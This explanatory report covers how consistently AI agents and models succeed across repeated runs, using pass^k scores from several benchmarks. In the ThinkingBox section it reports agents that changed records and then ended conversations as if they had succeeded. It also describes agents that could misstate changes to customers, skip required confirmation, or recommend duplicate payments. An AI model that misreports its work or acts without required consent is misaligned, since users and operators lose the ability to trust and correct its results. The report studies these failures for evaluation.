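Suppose a server is healthy on 80% of days, when a task succeeds with probability 0.95, and overloaded on the other 20%, when it succeeds with probability 0.2. The average success probability is 0.8. If all eight runs take place on one randomly chosen day, they all succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.95⁸ + 0.2 × 0.2⁸, or 53.1%. If the runs were independent, that probability would be 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. Running all eight on the same day also lowers the chance of at least one success, from almost 100% to 96.6%.

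Both figures for eight successes can be right. A shop with eight customers on the same day has a 53.1% chance of serving them all correctly. If the server's state changes independently from day to day, a shop with one customer a day for eight days has a 16.8% chance. The test should match the intended use.

Making all the runs in one afternoon also hides the problem. The tester would see a success rate near 95% or near 20%, and 100 more runs that afternoon would only measure that afternoon's rate more precisely. If the overload affects every task, adding tasks doesn't help, and neither does a bootstrap, which only resamples the same afternoon's results. The tester has to spread runs over different days and treat the number of days, as well as the number of tasks, as a limit on the evidence.

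If nobody resets the records between runs, one run can also directly affect the next, which may make pass^k lower than p^k. For example, a successful run might take the last pet bed in a shop's database, so the next run of the same exchange fails.

### What to report

A pass^k score needs five pieces of information beside it:

- **n and the number of tasks.** Five runs of 30 tasks and five runs of 500 tasks support very different claims.
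- **k.** It should be no larger than n if the score is a direct measurement.
- **The estimator.** The report should say whether it used the subset formula, the shortcut or a fitted curve.
- **The interval.** It should come from resampling tasks or from an exact method, with a note on whether it covers only these tasks or a wider range of work.
- **The settings.** These include the model version, harness, prompt, temperature, limits on time or tokens, scoring program, and dates of the runs. Singh and Singh point out that changing a limit, a prompt or a scorer changes p itself.

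For the example at the start of this section, a tester could write, "Pass^3 was 49% (95% interval 39% to 59%, resampling tasks), from three runs of each of 100 tasks, using the subset formula", followed by the settings. If k is larger than n, Singh and Singh recommend giving the range that the data allow. They also recommend that any single forecast name the forecasting model used and state how well it predicted runs not used to fit it.

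## How consistent are AI agents when they repeat a task?

The best AI agents of late 2026 succeed on every attempt at only about half of the tasks in a demanding test. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra passed all three runs on 48.8% of everyday assistant tasks, compared with a mean accuracy of 62.5%. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 runs on 47.5% of their business tasks, compared with a mean accuracy of 66.5%.

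### GPT-4o as a shop assistant

These measurements began in 2024 with τ-bench, which has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, plays a customer with a name, a request and some preferences. The agent talks to the customer, looks up and changes records through software tools, and has to follow a written policy. The shop allows only one exchange per order, so the agent has to ask about every item before it acts. In one failed run, a customer wanted to exchange "a couple of items". GPT-4o, as the agent, exchanged one of them straight away and then could not exchange the other.

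Success depends only on the final database and the facts given to the customer, so the conversation can take any course. This makes the check objective but slightly lenient. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent still passes if it processes the right return without asking the customer to confirm it, even though this breaks the policy.

GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models tested. It succeeded on 61.2% of runs at the shop and 35.2% at the airline, where the rules on baggage, refunds and flight changes are more complicated. But its pass^8 at the shop, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at the same task, was just under 25%.

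If GPT-4o had been equally likely to solve every shop task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or 1.9%. The measured figure is about 13 times higher, so GPT-4o must have been much more likely to solve some tasks than others. For example, it would get both its 61% average and its measured pass^8 if it always solved a quarter of the tasks and solved each of the rest 48% of the time. The real success rates were probably more varied, since Yao and colleagues ran an earlier model, GPT-4 Turbo, at least 40 times on each shop task and found success rates spread across the whole range.

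The size of the request explains some of the spread. Tasks that required more database changes were harder because the agent sometimes forgot part of the customer's request. For example, a customer might want a wrong address corrected on every order, and the agent would stop after checking one. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failures closely and found that 19% were incomplete work of this kind. In 55%, the agent gave wrong information or entered a wrong detail, such as the wrong model of lamp. In another 25%, it chose the wrong type of action.

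Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1, so most of the variation between runs probably began with the customer's wording.

### Everyday tasks, three runs each

ShellBench, from November 2026, has 100 tasks that its developers modelled on real requests to personal AI assistants. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for four friends, using 180 files of emails, chats, receipts, calendar entries and saved web pages. One saved page shows a restaurant as open, but according to an email, a private party has hired it for the evening. The agent has to write a short note that recommends a place, rules out the places that almost fit, and names the files it used to work out the budget and timing.

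Koc and colleagues tested 12 models in five harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenClaw, which Koc and several co-authors maintain. They used three levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts. They ran each task three times with every combination of model, harness and effort, except that they didn't run one model in one harness. This produced 53,100 runs. A run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task, including safety criteria such as keeping private information out of a reply.

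In the paper, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of individual runs. It passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three runs, and 48.8% all three times. The averages across all 59 pairings of a model with a harness were 44.4%, 61.2% and 28.2%. These three scores are enough to calculate the share of tasks an agent passed exactly once or exactly twice.

| | Passed 3 of 3 | Passed 2 of 3 | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed 0 of 3 |
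|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.8% | 14.8% | 11.5% | 24.9% |
| Average pairing | 28.2% | 15.6% | 17.4% | 38.8% |

GPT-6 Astra had mixed results across three runs on about a quarter of tasks, compared with a third for the average pairing. When it passed one run of a task, it had a 78% chance of passing the other two (48.8/62.5), compared with 64% for the average pairing.

These percentages are shares of groups of three runs, not of tasks. GPT-6 Astra had 1,500 groups, one for each combination of task, harness and effort level, and it passed all three runs in 48.8% of them. It could pass a task every time in Codex at high effort but fail some runs of the same task in Claude Code at low effort.

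The harness made a large difference for some models. GPT-6 Astra passed all three runs on 54.7% of tasks in Codex, the highest figure in the study, but on 37.7% in Claude Code. Its mean accuracy was also nine points lower in Claude Code.

A model's consistency could differ between harnesses even when its average accuracy was nearly the same. Gemini 4 Carbon had a mean accuracy of 54.6% in the Pi harness and 54.1% in Claude Code, but it passed all three runs 41.7% of the time in Pi and 33.3% in Claude Code. Muse Wonder Full, a model from Meta, averaged 49.4% in Codex and 48.7% in OpenClaw, and it passed all three runs 31.3% of the time in Codex and 24.3% in OpenClaw. With only 100 tasks, chance could account for part of a seven- or eight-point difference.

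Gemini 4 Carbon's average score in Claude Code barely changed over the three rounds of runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. But its score for passing all three times was 20.8 points below its mean accuracy, so at least 31% of its groups of runs included both passes and failures.

Some of the inconsistency may come from the grader. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the 12 models tested, also judged 90 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues had an automated judge assess 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. An agent could therefore do identical work three times and get a mixed result. Human annotators who checked a sample of the judge's decisions on single criteria agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. A single wrong fail can make an agent look inconsistent on a task it does correctly every time.

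Measured consistency also depends on the grading criteria. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 runs chose the right place, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed solely because the note didn't name the required files. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for this reason in eight of its nine runs in Codex but in only one of nine in OpenClaw. Someone who just wanted somewhere to eat would have found these agents very dependable, but someone who needed to check their reasoning would not. Across the whole test, dropping the criteria on naming sources and on outdated information would raise GPT-6 Astra's mean accuracy from 62.5% to 74.7%, and could not lower its score for three passes.

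Other criteria concern real harm. Among runs that met every correctness criterion, about one in ten failed a safety criterion. In a task about freight charges, 40% of runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. A failure like that would matter to almost any user, so not all the mixed results are due to strict marking.

Programming agents show a similar drop. In SWE Atlas, which also gives each task three runs, many agents succeeded in all three runs only a half or a third as often as they succeeded in at least one. The equivalent ratio in ShellBench is 65% for GPT-6 Astra and 46% for the average pairing. The two tests use different tasks and mostly different models, so the comparison can't establish that agents are less consistent at programming.

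### Business tasks, 20 runs each

Three runs can easily miss occasional failures. ThinkingBox-Bench, the set of 507 business tasks from Li and colleagues, is a much stricter check because it uses 20 runs per task.

The tasks take place at five fictional organisations: a shop, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consultancy. Each has its own policy, from 945 words at the shop to 3,684 at the hotel company. On average, a task needs between four and nine actions, depending on the organisation.

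Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which a hotel guest wants a quiet room, away from lifts and ice machines. The agent has to ask for the booking reference, add the request to the booking, and close the support ticket with the right resolution. It fails if it tells the guest that the request is on file but hasn't added it to the booking. It must also tell the guest that the room depends on availability. Only 30 of the 507 tasks check the final message in this way. In the other 477, an agent could change the records correctly, describe the changes wrongly to the customer, and still pass.

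As in τ-bench, another language model plays the customer. But here the agent's temperature is 1.0 and the customer's is 0.3, so the agent's own choices probably vary more from run to run than in τ-bench. The customer makes the same opening request in every run and reveals further details only when the agent asks.

Microsoft reported results for 12 models. GPT-5.4 came first, with a mean accuracy of 65.4%, and passed all 20 runs on 128 tasks, or 25.2% of the total. Li and colleagues later expanded the comparison to 18 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows 12 of them, with the number of tasks in each group.

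| Model | Mean accuracy | Always passed | Mixed | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 102 | 347 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 16 | 411 | 80 |
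| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.9% | 12 | 386 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 70 | 215 | 222 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.7% | 0 | 148 | 359 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.2% | 0 | 3 | 504 |

The pass^k curves of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 start one point apart. By k = 20, Claude Opus 5's score has fallen to 47.5% and GPT-5.4's to 25.2%, a difference of 22 points.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 also start one point apart, but GPT-6 Astra must be ahead by k = 6 at the latest. It passed 45.6% of tasks on every attempt, so its pass^k is at least 45.6% for every k up to 20. Based on the published figures, Kimi-K3's pass^6 can be at most 44.5%, which assumes that as many of its mixed tasks as possible succeeded 19 times in 20. The same reasoning puts GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 between 48% and 56%, close to its 48.8% on the very different tasks in ShellBench.

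A model can have few mixed tasks because it can't do a whole type of work. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 68.6% of runs at the shop but only 8.3% at the car insurer. Microsoft compared it with Kimi-K2.6, which had almost the same mean accuracy (37.7%, against 37.9% for Claude Opus 4.6). Claude Opus 4.6 always passed 70 tasks, and Kimi-K2.6 only 16. Li and colleagues later reported a lower mean for Claude Opus 4.6, 32.1%, but the same 70 always-passed tasks, which makes the contrast with Kimi-K2.6 sharper.

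In most failed runs, a tool call returned an error, failed a precondition or found no matching record, and the agent did not recover. This happened in 80% of a model's failed runs on average, and in 97% of GPT-6 Astra's. In one case, an employee who could read an internal system asked for permission to edit it. The agent tried to grant the permission directly, but the tool returned an error because the employee already had access. The policy required a new access request, and the run failed.

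A user would have had trouble spotting many of these failures. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent used a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the final tool response also contained no error message. A company can't repeat the failed runs if it doesn't know which ones failed, and repeating a run that already changed records may do more damage.

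The simulated customer can also make an agent look less consistent than it is. Li and colleagues used two AI judges to look for replies in which the customer invented or contradicted an important fact. In 1,000 sampled conversations per model, the judges flagged 53 customer replies to GPT-5.4 and nine to Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags in a sample drawn from all the models.

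Even rare faults of this kind matter when k is 20. If a confused customer spoiled 2% of runs at random, a perfect agent would pass 20 in a row only 67% of the time. Some of Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.4 in the number of tasks passed every time may therefore come from customers who kept to the facts. However, a flagged reply didn't necessarily cause a failure, and the agent may have prompted some of the invented facts by asking for details the customer didn't have.

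In other ways the simulated customers are easier than real ones. They don't get dates wrong on purpose, change their minds or lose patience, so an agent could be less consistent at a live help desk than in this test. Li and colleagues also excluded requests with several defensible outcomes, because each task needs a single correct final state. The test therefore can't detect an agent that resolves the same ambiguous request differently on different days.

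### Are more accurate agents also more consistent?

In ShellBench, the more accurate models were much more likely to repeat a success. The last column of the table below shows the score for three passes divided by mean accuracy.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Passed 3 of 3 | Gap | Chance of repeating a success twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 13.7 points | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 14.9 points | 76% |
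| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 15.6 points | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 13.9 points | 76% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 21.4 points | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 17.6 points | 63% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 points | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.7% | 19.4% | 20.3 points | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 19.4 points | 49% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 16.0 points | 55% |
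| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 13.6 points | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 10.3 points | 45% |

For the top four models, the chance of repeating a success twice was about three in four. For most of the models with means between 35% and 48%, it was about one in two. The gap in points follows a different pattern. It is largest in the middle of the table and smallest for GPT-6 Luna, which rarely passes anything.

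This ratio tends to favour accurate models, but GPT-6 Astra is more consistent than expected from its accuracy alone. Differences between runs of the same task made up a little over a third of the variation in its results, compared with about half for the average pairing of a model with a harness.

Models with similar accuracy could still differ in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full had almost the same mean accuracy, but Claude Opus 5.5's rate of passing all three runs was 3.4 points higher. GPT-6.1 Sol came within three points of GPT-6 Astra's rate of passing all three runs, at about a sixth of the estimated cost per run.

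Accuracy and consistency are less closely linked in ThinkingBox. Among the six models with mean accuracies between 57% and 67%, the number of tasks passed on every attempt ranged from 68 to 241. GPT-6 Astra had a lower mean than GPT-5.4, but there were 103 more tasks that it passed on every attempt. It also failed every attempt at 147 tasks, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4, so the results partly reflect that GPT-6 Astra could do a narrower set of tasks but did them more dependably.

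Newer versions of a model didn't all improve in the same way. From Kimi-K2.6 to Kimi-K3, mean accuracy rose by 20 points and always-passed tasks rose from 16 to 68, but the number of mixed tasks hardly changed, going from 411 to 408. From Qwen3.6-27B to Qwen3.8-27B, accuracy rose by 19 points and mixed tasks increased from 386 to 415. Both newer models passed many more tasks at least some of the time. But from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5, mean accuracy doubled, the number of always-passed tasks more than tripled, and mixed tasks fell from 215 to 160.

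*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a group at Princeton University, concluded that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of its measures, outcome consistency, treats repeated failure as consistent as well as repeated success, so changes in it over time are hard to interpret.

Suppose three successive versions of an agent have success probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% on every task. Two runs of the same task have the same outcome 82% of the time for the first version, 50% for the second and 82% for the third. By this measure, the agent got worse and then returned to its original level, even though its pass^3 rose with each version, from 0.1% to 12.5% to 72.9%.

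ThinkingBox contains real cases of this problem. MiniMax-M2.5 had the most consistent outcomes of any model in the study because it failed all 20 runs on 504 of the 507 tasks. Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-6 Astra were about equally consistent by their number of mixed tasks (148 and 129), but Qwen3.5-9B failed every run on all its other tasks, while GPT-6 Astra passed every run on 231.

An agent could go from never passing 100 tasks to always passing them and keep exactly the same outcome consistency score, so a flat trend in that score is weak evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy. The Princeton group's conclusion doesn't depend on this measure alone. The study also covers robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety, and an agent could repeat its successes more often without improving on any of those.

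Pass^k results are mixed on whether reliability lags behind mean accuracy. Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol fit that claim, since both succeed on more than half of their runs but pass fewer than a fifth of the tasks on every run. The top ThinkingBox results suggest the opposite. When Li and colleagues expanded the comparison, the best mean accuracy rose only from GPT-5.4's 65.4% to Claude Opus 5's 66.5%, while the highest number of tasks passed on every run rose from 128 to 241.

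## How consistent are models on single questions?

An agent's results can vary because a tool returns an error or a simulated customer words a request differently. A single question with a short answer removes both causes. Models are more consistent on such questions, but even the best sometimes make mistakes on questions that most people find easy.

The clearest evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind test of 18 models on 544 elementary questions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer four related questions correctly four times each to get credit, the same five averaged 85.8%.

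### Four versions of an easy question

The test questions, which Kelly and colleagues call prompts, cover 20 skills, including arithmetic, counting objects and following strict format instructions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question (the seed) and three variations. Faisal (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Each model answered every prompt six times, without a system prompt, web search or code execution. Kelly and colleagues used only single questions so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools or harness.

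They began with social-media posts that showed new models making silly mistakes, and used a pilot set of 500 prompts to separate the skills involved. They then wrote new seed questions. Each had to test only one skill, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that ordinary people could answer it, and that a leading model's failure would look absurd.

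### Sixteen right answers

The main score, *family pass^4*, is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers.

Six answers to a prompt can form 15 different groups of four. The subset formula gives the share of those groups in which all four answers are correct.

| Right answers out of six | Groups of four with no mistake | Estimate for the prompt |
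|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| 5 | 5 of 15 | 33.3% |
| 4 | 1 of 15 | 6.7% |
| 3 or fewer | 0 of 15 | 0% |

The family's estimate is the product of the estimates for its four prompts. If a model gets 23 of 24 answers right, three prompts score 1 and the fourth scores 1/3, so the family scores 1/3. Two mistakes on different prompts lower the family's score to 1/9, and two on the same prompt lower it to 1/15.

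The published scores are consistent with families receiving partial credit. The best score, 92.4%, equals 125.7 of the 136 families, but the total would be a whole number if every family scored either 1 or 0.

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the confidence intervals come from resampling whole families, because the answers within a family are related. Each model gave 3,264 answers, but the sample size for judging chance error is 136, the number of families. A score of 92.4% has a standard error of up to 2.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 88% to 97%.

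### GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes are concentrated

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4, at 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Sol came second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. Google's flagship Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is nearly three standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

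The ranking differs from the one for agents. In ShellBench, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of passing all three runs of a task came within two points of the rate for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of OpenAI's model. On these elementary questions, Claude Fable 5.2 is 19 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try, so about one answer in 45 was wrong. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, takes the top score to mean that the best model still gets about one easy question in 13 wrong, but that figure is the share of four-question families it failed.

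If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% chance of answering each prompt correctly, its family pass^4 would be 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. The actual score is 22 points higher, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families.

GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate of 97.8% over 3,264 answers means about 72 were wrong. Under the subset formula, a family with any wrong answer loses at least two thirds of its credit. The model lost credit equal to only 10.3 families, so the wrong answers fall in at most 15 families. It answered correctly all 24 times on each of the other 121 or more families.

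This makes GPT-6.2 Astra more like the invented Model B, which always failed the same task, than Model A, whose failures were scattered across tasks. Someone who identified the 15 or fewer problem families could avoid those kinds of questions. But six answers per prompt are too few to rule out occasional mistakes on the other 121.

Kelly and colleagues also report *family pass@4*, which credits a model for solving a family at least once, and call the difference between this score and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap. The top five models all scored 100% on family pass@4. The gap ranged from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 points.

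The meaning of the 100% score depends on what counts as solving a family once. If every prompt needs at least one right answer, these models answered every question correctly at least once. If one right answer to any of the four prompts is enough, the score is very easy to reach. A model with a 25% chance of success on each answer would get at least one right answer out of 16 about 99% of the time.

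### Same question or changed question?

A model can fail a family of questions because it answers the same prompt differently from one call to the next, or because it can't handle one of the variations. Family pass^4 doesn't separate these two problems, although they need different solutions.

Two invented models, E and F, answer the same family of four prompts. Model E always answers the first three correctly and always fails the fourth. Model F has a 93% chance of success on each prompt.

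| Score | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 75% | 93% |
| Pass^4: same prompt, four right answers | 75% | 74.8% |
| One right answer to each of the four prompts | 0% | 74.8% |
| Family pass^4 | 0% | 31.3% |

The models have almost the same pass^4, but Model E's success varies only between prompts, while Model F's varies only between identical calls. If a user repeats a question to Model E, the answer will be just as right or wrong as before, but a different question may reveal a weakness. Repeating the same question can be enough to reveal a mistake by Model F.

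Subtracting family pass^4 from ordinary pass^4 doesn't isolate the effect of the variations. All four prompts are equally hard for Model F, but its score still falls from 74.8% to 31.3%, only because it has to give 16 right answers instead of four.

A fair comparison uses the same number of answers on both sides. The tester can compare the chance of four right answers to one prompt, averaged over the family, with the chance of one right answer to each of the four prompts. If the success probabilities are p₁ to p₄, the comparison is between

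(p₁⁴ + p₂⁴ + p₃⁴ + p₄⁴)/4 and p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

The left side is never smaller than the right, and the two are equal only if the model is equally likely to answer every prompt correctly. The difference is 75 points for Model E and zero for Model F. Six answers per prompt are enough to estimate both sides.

GPT-6.2 Astra's totals don't show whether its mistakes are concentrated in single prompts or spread across several. Its roughly 72 mistakes fall in 11 to 15 families, which is five to seven mistakes for every 24 answers in those families. That rate could come from one prompt that fails nearly every time or from mistakes scattered over all four prompts in a family.

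When a model does clearly better on one prompt than another, the cause may be the picture rather than the wording. Changing the objects or layout can make a picture harder to see, so a model that fails only the version with overlapping mugs may still understand the question.

### Most mistakes come from reading images

Of the 544 prompts, 316 (in 79 families) include images and 228 (in 57 families) use only text. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in another 23%.

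Prompts with images are harder than text prompts. They would account for most of the mistakes even if both formats were equally hard, because they make up 58% of the prompts. But even if all of the remaining 27% of wrong answers came from text prompts, a model would be about twice as likely to make a mistake on a prompt with an image. The difference is larger if some of those answers also came from prompts with images.

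Kelly and colleagues also tested whether models do better when they reason for longer. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. This may be because a model that miscounts the mugs then reasons from the wrong count, whereas with text it can reread the exact words or symbols.

More reasoning therefore does little for a company that uses a model to read delivery photos, but it can do more for one that uses a model to follow written rules. The models' scores also depend on how much reasoning each was set to do, so changing that setting could change their ranking.

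### How far the exam's results apply

Kelly and colleagues left out seeds that their five trial models always answered correctly, so the 92.4% doesn't describe easy questions in general. Models should do better on a random sample of everyday questions.

However, the filter could also select questions that don't reveal a serious weakness. One wrong answer out of 20 (four from each of the five models) was enough for a seed to be selected. Even if every model had a 99% chance of answering a seed correctly, at least one of the 20 answers would be wrong 18% of the time.

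Google sells some of the models in the comparison, so it has an interest in the results. Only 112 prompts (28 families) are public, and outsiders can't inspect the other 432, which makes the results harder to check independently. Keeping those prompts private does stop other developers from training models on the answers.

Of the five trial models, two were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's. The test uses questions that the trial models failed, so if later models share weaknesses with earlier ones from the same company, it would be harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. This might explain part of GPT-6.2 Astra's lead, but the selection rule alone isn't enough to tell how much.

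For each seed, at least three of four human raters answered correctly, and the raters' average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher, at 97.8%, but its figure covers the variations as well as the seeds. The raters' figure doesn't show how consistent people are, because a person who has understood a question may give the same answer every time.

Marking errors also lower family pass^4 more than mean accuracy, because all 16 answers in a family must be marked right. If a marker wrongly rejected one correct answer in 200, a perfect model's mean accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point, but its family pass^4 would fall to 0.995¹⁶, or 92.3%, almost exactly GPT-6.2 Astra's score.

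Future versions of the exam may be harder. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress over the previous six months. Google invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, through a competition on the data-science contest website Kaggle. If Google adds those questions, an unchanged model's score could fall, so scores from different versions won't be comparable.

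### Medical questions with four options

Some models are almost perfectly consistent on multiple-choice questions, including the ones they get wrong. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) asked 13 models 1,273 questions, three times each. The models chose the same option all three times on 92.3% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model.

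Luna Decisions, one of the most consistent models, scored 89.08% in each of three runs. It answered 1,134 questions correctly every time, gave the same wrong answer every time on 137, and failed to give a valid answer to the same two questions in each run. Its pass^3 is therefore also 89.08%.

Another model, JEV, scored 88.30%, 87.98% and 88.14% across three runs and changed its answer on 24 questions. Its pass^3 was therefore between 86.9% and 88.0%, close to its mean accuracy of 88.1%. JEV gave the same wrong answer all three times on at least 129 questions. Comparing its answers across runs could reveal mistakes on at most 24 questions and would miss more than five times as many. CliniCARE-Bench found a less extreme version of this pattern of repeated errors.

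The study also recorded the probabilities that models gave to the four options. JEV's probability for its chosen answer stayed exactly the same across the three runs on only 45% of questions, but the average change between two runs was about 1.5 percentage points. A change that small will rarely alter the top choice unless two options are nearly tied. This helps explain why JEV's answers were so stable even though its probabilities varied.

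### Harder questions

Consistency is lower when a model has to work out a long solution, as in the competition maths tests used to introduce G-Pass@k. On very hard questions, many failures happen because the model can't find the answer at all. *PANINI-DR* (2026) ran SLEUTH, a system that researches answers, eight times on each of 150 questions. Its mean accuracy was 55.5%, and it answered 70.0% of the questions correctly at least once. The 45 questions it never solved account for two thirds of its failed runs. Making SLEUTH more consistent on the questions it sometimes solves could therefore raise its mean accuracy to 70% at most.

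Researchers also use repeated answers to estimate a model's confidence. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) collected 20 answers to each clinical question from each of 31 models. It scored the most common answer and used the spread of answers to measure confidence. Ties between valid options went to the one that came first alphabetically, so a model that answered A ten times and C ten times would get full credit if A was right and none if C was right. Its pass^20 on that question would be zero either way.

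### When the question is at fault

Asking the same question many times can also reveal a faulty question or answer key. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, collected 20 answers to each question from every model in a series ordered from weakest to strongest. Stronger models should normally be more likely to answer correctly, so the researchers marked a question for review if stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. Their threshold should wrongly flag no more than about 5% of sound questions.

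Researchers using six Qwen3 models flagged 56% of the questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but only 8% of those in MATH, a set of maths problems. When they inspected some of the flagged questions, they found faults in the content or scoring.

A wrong answer key can produce this pattern. Suppose the key to a four-option question says B but the correct answer is C. A weak model that guesses will match the key about a quarter of the time, while a strong model that always answers C will never match it. The strong model's pass^k on that question is zero for every k, so its results look like those of a model that can't do the task.

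A flagged question may be well written but contain a tempting wrong option that misleads stronger models, while weaker ones sometimes guess correctly. Someone has to read the question to find out whether it is faulty.

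## Why does the same model succeed once and fail the next time, and what helps?

A model can fail a task it has just passed because it picks different words, because the server rounds numbers differently, or because the simulated customer or the computer screen has changed. Making the output identical every time removes some of this variation but doesn't correct wrong answers. Clearer instructions, checks on an agent's actions before they take effect, and further training have all raised pass^k, though not for every model.

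### Random choice of words

The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 0.94 and 0.06, and raising it to 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. At temperature 0, the software always picks the more probable token, which in this example is the right one.

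If success depended only on that token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise pass^8 from 16.8% to 61.6%. But a lower temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, even when it is wrong. If the right token has a probability of 0.2 at temperature 1, its probability falls to 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and at temperature 0 the model never picks it.

Testers don't all use the same temperature. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared popular testing libraries and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the same model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration.

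### Why temperature 0 isn't enough

Answers can still vary at temperature 0 because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

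A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch. Its software may divide up the additions differently depending on the batch size, so the same request can produce slightly different totals on a quiet server and a busy one. Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison (2025), says this changing load is the primary reason nearly all such services give varying answers.

Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, and the result was identical to the last digit every time. It ran this test because many people had blamed the variation in a model's output on parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order.

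A tiny rounding difference changes the answer only if the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. In a long answer, a near tie is likely to occur somewhere. Course slides from UNC Charlotte describe an experiment in which Thinking Machines sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. Chugh reports in *Batch-Invariant Kernels* that all 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued one way and eight another.

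Thinking Machines then switched to *batch-invariant* routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines make the server slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% in SGLang, software for running models on servers, compared with 61.5% in Thinking Machines' version. SGLang also lets users set a *seed*, a number that fixes the random draws, so answers can repeat exactly even above temperature 0.

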